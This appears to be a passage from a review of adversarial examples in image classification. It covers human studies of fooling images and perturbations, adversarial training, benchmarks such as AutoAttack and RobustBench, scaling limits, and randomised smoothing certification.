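| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, so the original finding still holds, but much of the agreement is weak. With 48 labels, people matched the machine on about five images, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half the images.

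The average also hides large differences between images. One image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and most people chose that label. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. AlexNet's label was on average the ninth or tenth most popular answer, although Zhou and Firestone found it among the top five for 63% of the images. Both figures can be right, since a minority of images with very unpopular labels would worsen the average rank.

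### Choosing a label and recognising an object

Choosing between offered labels is much easier than recognising an object from the picture alone, because a person can succeed by ruling out the wrong labels. Someone who sees only an orange curve can reject "penguin" and choose "volcano" without seeing a volcano.

To estimate how well this strategy works, suppose a person notices one feature of an image, rules out the half of the labels that don't fit it, and guesses among the rest. The table compares this imaginary guesser with the people in the two studies.

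| Labels offered with the image | Imaginary guesser | People |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and one random label | 75% | 74% |
| Machine's label and three random labels | 47% | 50% |
| Machine's label and three that share its visible features | 25% | 28.5% |
| All 48 labels | 4% | 10% |

The guesser recognises nothing, yet it does nearly as well as people in the first three rows. In the last row, a person who recognised three of the 48 images and guessed the rest the same way would score about 10%. Because guessing can come this close to people's scores, 74% agreement between two labels is poor evidence of recognition, though the match does not prove that people used this strategy.

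The two middle rows come from an experiment in which Dujmović and colleagues tested this idea. They showed 100 people ten of the pattern images and asked them to choose between the machine's label and three alternatives that seemed to fit the picture equally well. For the orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Another 100 people saw the same images with random alternatives. The competing labels cut agreement with the machine from 49.8% to 28.5%, only just above the 25% expected from guessing.

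Agreement between people and the network also depended on which fooling image represented a class. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which looked most and least like the object. When the alternative labels were chosen at random, new participants scored well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. If the network and people shared a concept of a penguin, both the best and the worst "penguin" images should have looked at least slightly like one to people.

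Experiments with static have given conflicting results. People agreed with the classifier more often than chance on Zhou and Firestone's eight static images, but not on static evolved to fool an MNIST network, when they chose among ten digits. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, using a gradient search that started from random pixels. People saw three of these images at a time, with photographs of the target class, and chose the one that was supposed to contain the object. They performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single image. The eight earlier images may therefore be unusual. The evolutionary search had produced static that the network classified confidently for only a few ImageNet classes, perhaps those where a crude central shape was enough.

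Zhou and Firestone argue that the network and the participants were both picking the best available label. They do not claim that people spontaneously recognised most of the images. They point out that a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, whereas a classifier has no way to express the difference. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network was over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available, including the competing ones that confused people. That comparison somewhat favours the critics, because the search had selected the images for their effect on the network, and nobody can run the same search on a person.

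In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images that ten different networks confidently labelled the same way. When given competing labels, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. If the networks agreed because they detected something really in the image, people might have been expected to detect it too. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they were not answering at random.

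A better test of recognition would let people decline to name anything. Borji included a "cannot tell" option in a test that used photographs turned into colour noise, which the network still labelled correctly. The five people in his pilot did worse than the network, as expected, but five are too few to show whether optimised noise makes images harder to recognise than random noise of the same size does.

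The evidence supports a narrower version of the first claim. Some pattern images resemble the object in the label, and many others share a colour or shape with it. People have not shown that they can recognise static made by a gradient search.

### Perturbed photographs at a glance

Testing the second claim is harder, because a perturbed photograph of a cat still clearly shows a cat, which can mask any effect of the perturbation. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by showing images for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. Under these conditions people made some errors even on unaltered images, so a small additional effect could show up in the error rate.

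No one can compute an input gradient through a human brain, so the researchers relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They optimised each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once. They gave each network an initial layer that blurs the image towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the perturbation could not depend on details viewers would miss. The L∞ threshold was 32 brightness levels, four times the usual 8 for colour photographs. A perturbation of that size is noticeable, but anyone with time to look can still see clearly what the original object is.

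The 38 participants classified images as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but destroys its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the labels that two test networks assigned on fewer than 1.5% of images. Participants made more errors with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones, although the evidence was borderline for spiders and snakes.

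People might make more errors simply because the perturbation hid useful information in the image. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation had a threshold of 40 levels in this condition. In all three groups, people chose the targeted class more than half the time, which a simple loss of image quality would not explain.

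Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to use the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, since the threshold, class pairs and number of participants match. Aligned perturbations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped ones. In a separate cat-and-dog test without a time limit, 50 people mislabelled 13.5% of the images with aligned perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the effect at 32 levels may come from perturbations covering the parts of a picture that distinguish the two animals.

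### Perturbed photographs with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested thresholds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and let people look for as long as they wanted. They showed two altered copies of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class, rather than asking what an image showed. The original content was the same in both copies, so it could not determine the answer. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants.

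- In one, both copies showed an object of the class in question. One perturbation made networks more confident in that class, and the other made them less confident.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards the class in question, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- In the last, the two perturbations aimed at different wrong classes, and the question alternated between those classes.

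Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In the first, people might simply prefer the sharper copy. The flipped control equalises the size of the perturbations, but one copy may still look more distorted. The last design avoids both problems, because a general preference for one copy could not explain why people's choices changed with the question. However, its questions can sound absurd, such as which of two photographs of an omelette looks more like a cat.

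In all three experiments, people chose the copy that the networks favoured more often than chance. Averaged over the four thresholds, the difference was about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the threshold but was already detectable at 2 levels.

With perturbations of 2 levels in the last experiment, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, and a network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If viewers detect the perturbation's meaning on some trials and guess on the rest, people would have detected it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. Establishing the effect in people took hundreds of participants, whereas a single network is affected on most images.

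The perturbations also did not change what people thought the photographs showed. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even with perturbations of 16 levels. The second claim is therefore nearly right about which object people report, but wrong about the perturbations having no influence at all.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people that used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image and 1/255 as its example of one that may be difficult to detect. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* calls perturbations of 2/255 imperceptible because the altered images pass cut-offs on SSIM and one other image-quality score. Passing those cut-offs does not rule out a bias like the one Veerabadran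 and colleagues measured at 2/255.

The shared bias probably comes from patterns in natural images that both people and networks have learned. Perturbations made with convolutional networks and with transformers both influenced people, although transformers process images very differently from the visual cortex. In a comparison at 16 levels, people more often preferred the transformer's perturbations, which tended to follow the edges of objects. This fits the idea that some of the features behind adversarial perturbations carry real information. But the size of the human bias on an image correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.29) with a separate network's bias, so people and networks evidently weigh much of that information differently.

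Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss the finest perturbations because eyes and screens have limits, rather than because people categorise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues think this cannot be the main reason. Changing an object's colours or pose can also fool a network, and people see such changes clearly but disregard them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the remaining question of whether people would use a network's features for their own categories even if they could recognise them.

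### Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks

Perturbations affect people much more when they come from adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three trained on perturbations with L2 norms of up to 1, 3 or 10. With each version, they altered photographs by projected gradient descent, either to move the network's output away from the correct class or to make the network classify them as a particular wrong one.

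The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, without a noise mask afterwards, and then chose among nine classes such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 30 from the ordinary network had almost no effect on their answers. When perturbations of the same size came from the network trained on perturbations of norm 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on people seeing the image only briefly.

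Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and random noise with a norm of up to 30 does not change people's answers. Blending in a photograph of the target class, limited to the same norm, did not change them either. People's answers, like a classifier's, therefore depend on the direction of the change as well as its size.

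However, a norm of 30 is large by the usual standards for attacks on networks. On a 224×224 colour image, it means a typical change of about 20 brightness levels in every pixel value, so none of these perturbations at full size would fit within the 8/255 threshold. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a norm of only 19. Some of Gaziv and colleagues' images may also contain a real picture of the target class, in which case people who report seeing it are correct. Elsayed and colleagues had already warned that any attempt to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

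The same method works from noise. When Gaziv and colleagues started with uniform random images instead of photographs, people chose the target class 70% of the time. An adversarially trained network can thus turn noise into an image people associate with the intended label, which the searches on ordinary networks rarely did. But the images for some classes were unconvincing, and participants again had to choose one of nine animals, with no option to say they saw nothing.

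An attacker can use a network's own gradient to find perturbations that fool it, but must use a substitute network to find ones that fool people. Every result on people is therefore a lower limit on how easily a perturbation could mislead them. To make the comparison fairer, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network of the same kind as the substitute that had not guided the search. People still needed perturbations about twice as large for the same disruption, and ordinary networks were far more fragile than either people or the second network.

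### Shared features without shared categories

The success of these perturbations suggests that adversarially trained networks have learned some of the features that people use, but it does not establish that they draw the boundaries between classes in the same places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255 and used an image generator to produce 1,008 object-like pictures, each of which two of the classifiers assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes, with ten judging each image.

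Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the choices for images designed to make it disagree with another network. The average over the four had to be 50%, because one of the two networks matched the person's answer on each choice, but no network did better than the others. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, each network matched their answer only about half the time.

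Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a better estimate of the general gap between robust classifiers and people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier results by noting that adversarial training constrains a network only near its training photographs. Their generated images lie outside those regions, where training gives no direct guidance about the correct boundary. Two people also had to choose between offered labels in this study, but they agreed strongly with each other, which shows that the images contained enough information for a consistent answer.

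Comparisons with brain recordings also give mixed results. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used scans of human brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports that adversarially trained models, unlike standard ones, respond to small image changes along directions that match the brain's tuning. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and found no gain in overall similarity, and even a slight drop. The networks' average correlation was 0.69 with one another and 0.27 with the monkeys.

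## Training and certifying classifiers to hold their prediction within the threshold

Ordinary training lowers a classifier's loss on the training photographs but does not control its loss on slightly altered copies of them. Adversarial training controls the loss on altered copies by searching for the most damaging copy of each photograph within the threshold and training on that copy. Other methods prove that no perturbation within a certain distance can change the predicted label.

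### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* writes adversarial training as one problem with two parts:

choose weights θ to minimise the average over training images of [the maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

With the network's weights fixed, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation of each image that maximizes the loss. Training adjusts the weights as usual, but it minimizes the loss on these perturbed images instead of the originals. If the maximum loss for an image is close to zero, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network.

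One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed, move each image to a random point within the threshold, and run projected gradient descent from there to raise the loss.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, still using the correct labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then throw the altered images away.

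The two-pixel classifier from the projected gradient descent example can also illustrate a training step. Its logit gap was 10x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 × max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.6) − 10.6. The attack moved an image of class A to pixel values 0.70 and 0.93, where the gap was 0.12 and the classifier labeled it B with 53% confidence. The loss for the correct label A is −ln(0.47), or 0.755, and its slope with respect to the gap is B's probability, 0.53. The gradient is therefore 0.53 × 0.70 = 0.37 for the weight of 10, 0.53 × 0.93 = 0.49 for the weight of 4, and 0.53 for the constant. The term with the maximum is zero at this image, so its weights don't change. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights become 9.963 and 3.951, and the constant becomes −10.653. The gap at the altered image falls to −0.005, which restores the label A.

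The classifier is still not robust around this image. Pixel values of 0.70 and 0.95 are also within the threshold, and at that point the gap is still 0.07, so the classifier gives the label B. The attack had missed this point, even though it was the worst one within the threshold. Training therefore has to repeat the attack with each new set of weights, and it never corrects errors that a weak attack fails to find.

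A theorem by John Danskin justifies the third step for smooth functions, because it implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. ReLU networks are not smooth, and projected gradient descent finds the maximum only approximately, but Madry and colleagues found that the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, so if a much worse perturbation existed, it was hard to find with gradients.

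### From one gradient step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version that took less computation in 2014. Their loss gave equal weight to the original image and a copy altered by one step of the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.25, training with this loss cut a maxout network's error rate on such copies from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its mean confidence on the remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. A larger network misclassified 1.14% of them without adversarial training and 0.78% with it.

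The 17.9% error rate seems too low, because perturbations made for the original network caused the adversarially trained one to misclassify 19.6% of digits. An attacker who knows a network's weights should do at least as well as one who uses another network, so the single-step attack evidently missed some perturbations that would have worked.

Madry and colleagues later confirmed that training on a single step can fail. With large thresholds, their networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the fast gradient sign method produces, but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Training on the stronger attack gave these accuracies:

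| Attack | MNIST, threshold 0.3 | CIFAR-10, threshold 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, more steps | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The hardest MNIST test also restarted the attack 20 times. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

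Very small networks trained on the strong attack gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Madry and colleagues explain that the boundary between labels has to go around a whole box of allowed images for each photograph instead of a single point.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Each step of the attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the computation grows with the number of steps, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate that a round of training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

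### Defences that only blocked the attack

A defence can stop an attack from finding perturbations without removing them. Suppose an engineer multiplies all of a network's logits by 100. A lead of 5 for the correct class becomes a lead of 500, and the other classes' probabilities become so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so projected gradient descent cannot move. But every image keeps its label, so the perturbations that fooled the network before still fool it. Rounding the network's internal values blocks the gradient in a similar way.

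Testing with only the fast gradient sign method can also produce impossibly high accuracy. Madry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ threshold of 0.7, which is large enough to turn every image into the same grey square.

Researchers can catch such failures with an adaptive attack, one designed around the particular defence, but adaptive attacks take time and differ from paper to paper. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists its parts:

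- **APGD-CE** is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size, using the ordinary training loss.
- **APGD-DLR** uses a ratio of gaps between logits instead, which stays the same if someone multiplies all the logits by 100.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient.

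An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended networks, they often found robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences on the same test images and thresholds. It generally excludes networks that add randomness or run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image, because these features can hinder a standard attack without improving robustness.

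Some defences at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table failed almost completely. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, has an accuracy of 93.79% on unaltered photographs and 0.26% under attack. *ClusTR*, another defence from that year, has 91.03% and 0.00%. Both did about as badly under attack as the undefended network in the table, which has 94.78% and 0%.

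AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of networks with MeanSparse, an addition to already trained networks that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The network's response is then flat over small ranges, so the gradient there is zero. With MeanSparse, the most robust CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. An attack that computed gradients as though the flat step were smooth reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack reduced another MeanSparse network's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

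### The highest robust accuracies

On 2 April 2026, a large convolutional network from Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard when models were ranked by accuracy under the best known attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists a transformer with MeanSparse as the ImageNet leader as of July 2026. The ImageNet ranking uses AutoAttack alone, so a stronger attack might lower the leader's accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher ImageNet result from a vision transformer with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned web images.

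| Test | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader on RobustBench, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The figures for the two datasets are not comparable, because the ImageNet threshold is half as large. Even the best CIFAR-10 network mislabels about one photograph in four when an attacker may change each value by 8 levels. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, so progress there has paused.

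Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by splitting it into two stages. The first stage, which was much longer, used small images and a one- or two-step attack. The second used larger images and a three-step attack. Training took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best network, and they estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the two stages.

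### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images, but they rarely report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. Bunzel made that comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. On average, the robust models were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 with an L2 threshold of 0.5, a weaker requirement, the average gap was 3.5 points. The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because Bunzel found an exact match for every design, whereas about 60% of the CIFAR comparisons use a related design.

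These averages include many older models. The ten most robust networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier of any design. Part of the recent improvement comes from extra training images, which might also have made an ordinary network more accurate.

Training the same network with and without adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this with three sizes of an image transformer called XCiT. With ordinary training, the three networks labelled 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Adversarial training lowered these figures by about 10 percentage points.

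The fragile-features explanation predicts some loss of accuracy, because a network that doesn't use fragile features has less useful evidence. Better training methods could still narrow the accuracy gap, as they have on CIFAR-10.

### How far larger networks and more data could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone would solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack, including one that for perfect synthetic images becomes

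loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula was useful at ordinary scales, where it indicated that the previous best network was too large for its training budget. That network had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. The same approach with a larger budget produced the 73.71% network.

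The long-range forecast is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates the curve to hundreds of millions of times more computation. It also assumes the study's training methods and family of networks.

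To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered test images their best network had mislabelled. They classified about 64% of them correctly on average, and did about 25% better on the unaltered versions. If people would also correctly label all 7,371 altered images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, correctly labelled 44.12% of the same 2,629 images, which would give it an overall accuracy of 85.31% under the same assumption.

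The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. An image was valid if at least two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one altered photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

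This is direct evidence that a small threshold does not always preserve the true class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true class changed for about 7% of the test photographs when the perturbations came from a very robust network. The exact figure is uncertain because only three people, all from the research team, took part, and many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise even unaltered. The agreement between the human estimate and the fitted limit may also be partly coincidental. But the study shows that 100% robust accuracy is an unreasonable target for this test, since a classifier could reach it only by giving some images labels that people would reject.

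### Beyond the training threshold

Adversarial training uses only perturbations within one threshold, and robustness can fall quickly outside it. The MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained with a threshold of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above that value. They also reported that it kept fairly good accuracy against L2 perturbations with a norm of 4.5. The reported accuracy was probably too high, because later attacks fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network with L2 perturbations whose median norm was only 1.15.

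Wang and colleagues took networks trained only against L∞ perturbations and tested them against perturbations measured by two other norms. One of these, the L1 norm, adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a threshold of 75 is enough to turn 25 black pixels white.

| Network, trained at L∞ 4/255 | Unaltered | L∞ 4/255 | L2 of 2 | L1 of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 73.5% | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
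| Swin-B | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Some robustness carried over to norms not used in training, especially in the largest network. But L1 attacks, which can change a few pixels by a large amount, still fooled that network on more than half of the photographs. The MultiRobustBench test combined nine attack types with 20 strengths each. According to *Auto-ART*, the 16 defended networks in the test did worse than random guessing when each was scored on the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

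### Randomised smoothing

Robust accuracy is always provisional, because a better attack may lower it. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a way to certify robustness in the L2 norm. It takes an ordinary network, called the base classifier, and uses it to build a new classifier in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add separate Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
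2. Run the base classifier on every copy.
3. Return the label that the most copies receive.

A small perturbation shifts all the noisy copies of an image by the same amount. The noise is much larger than this shift, so the copies come from almost the same range of images as before, and the share of votes for each label cannot change much.

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of the image the winning label. To find how far p can fall when the image is shifted by δ, with L2 norm r, consider the set of all images that get this label. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so whether a point becomes more or less likely depends only on its position along the direction of the shift. The points furthest back, on the side the image moves away from, proportionally lose the most probability. In the worst case, the set therefore contains everything behind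 a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and nothing beyond it.

The boundary's position follows from p. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For the region behind the boundary to have probability p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of the original image. After a shift of r towards it, the probability of the winning label is

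Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half, so the label still wins the vote, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. A perturbation of norm 1.0 would leave the label with at least 62.8% of the votes, since 2.326 − 1.0/0.5 = 0.326 and Φ(0.326) = 0.628. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and beyond that another label could win. This bound covers the worst case, a flat boundary in the worst position. Real boundaries rarely match it, so the label may hold for larger perturbations.

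Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates a lower bound from a sample. It uses a small batch of noisy copies to choose the label that is probably the most common, then tests that label on a fresh batch. If every copy in the fresh batch gets that label, 688 copies are enough to establish p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, because 0.99 to the power 688 is just under 0.001. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a proof by interval bound propagation. The table shows how the number of copies needed grows with the radius when σ is 0.5 and every copy gets the same label.

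| Lower bound on p | Certified L2 radius | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 66 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 | 6,905 |
| 99.99% | 1.86 | 69,075 |

Ten times as much computation increases the radius by only 0.3 to 0.5. If some copies disagree, the program needs more copies to reach the same bound.

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 brightness levels, which hides most detail in a photograph, so engineers usually train the base classifier on noisy images. This noise has a typical L2 norm of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image and 194 on a 224×224 colour image, but the certificate covers only perturbations with a norm up to 1.16. The difference reflects the same √n relation that makes optimised perturbations so much smaller than random noise of equal effect.

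A given L2 radius also covers smaller L∞ perturbations as images get larger. A perturbation that changes every value by the same amount reaches an L2 norm of 1.16 at about 5.3 levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but at only 0.76 of a level on a 224×224 image. Certifying the ImageNet threshold of 4/255 this way would require a radius of 6.1. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to mislabel fewer than one noisy copy in 10³³, and no sample could be large enough to establish that.

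For L∞ thresholds, other methods calculate bounds layer by layer, but they greatly reduce accuracy. RobustBench includes one network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two close figures. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, less than half the accuracy of the leading adversarially trained network. It may not be the best certified result, since it dates from 2020 and RobustBench concentrates on defences without proofs.

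A certified radius also does not guarantee that the label is right. If the base classifier labels nearly all noisy copies of a static image "lion", randomised smoothing certifies "lion" for that image and every image within the radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem for photographs by counting only correct labels, but none of the classifier's labels is correct for a fooling image.

### Robust training and noise images

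Fooling images and adversarial perturbations are both made by adjusting pixels to change a classifier's scores, so making the scores less sensitive to small adjustments should affect both. Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that gradient ascent from noise on an adversarially trained network tends to produce recognisable objects. On an ordinary network, the same procedure mostly produces static or meaningless texture. Gaziv and colleagues' results support this finding, since their volunteers usually picked the intended animal when shown images made with adversarially trained networks.

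A plausible reason is that an ordinary network's score for "dog" rises with many tiny changes that have no visible pattern. Adversarial training removes much of that response near the training photographs, so the search has to make larger changes to raise the score, such as adding ears and fur. A recognisable dog made from noise is not a fooling image, because the label matches what people see.

Training a classifier to hold its prediction within the threshold does not ensure low confidence on images that show nothing. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to keep the same label when a photograph is slightly altered, but it does not constrain the output on noise. ACET lowers confidence near noise but does not protect against altered photographs.

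Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined the two approaches. In outline, their training minimises

the average over photographs of [the maximum loss within the threshold] + λ × the average over unfamiliar images of [the maximum penalty for confidence within the threshold].

The first term trains the network to keep the correct label on the worst copy of each photograph, and the second trains it to spread its probability evenly on the worst copy of each unfamiliar image. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

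A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists their jointly trained ResNet-50 at 91.08% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 72.91% under attack with an L2 threshold of 0.5. A ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training had 90.83% and 69.24%. So protecting the network on unfamiliar images did not have to reduce its accuracy or robustness on photographs. But the jointly trained network also used extra data, which may explain some of its lead, and the leaderboard does not test confidence on noise. According to Bunzel, the best accuracy under attack at this threshold has since risen to 87.28%, with a larger network that was not tested on unfamiliar images.

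Researchers have also begun to defend models that connect images with text. Wang and colleagues trained a large transformer to match perturbed web images to their captions. They took the text half of the model from an existing CLIP-style system and kept it fixed, then trained the image half to keep each image close to its own caption and far from the others, even under attack. This shows that adversarial training can work without a fixed list of classes. However, the published tests measure only how well the model assigns ImageNet labels, so they do not show whether it would resist noise optimised to match a caption, like the images that fooled CLIP.

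*Auto-ART* cites work on multimodal agents, which use a language model to interpret images and operate software. That work found systematic weaknesses under perturbation, both in how the agents link words to parts of an image and in how they use tools. A robust image classifier inside such an agent would solve only part of the problem, because an attacker can target the agent's actions instead of its object labels.
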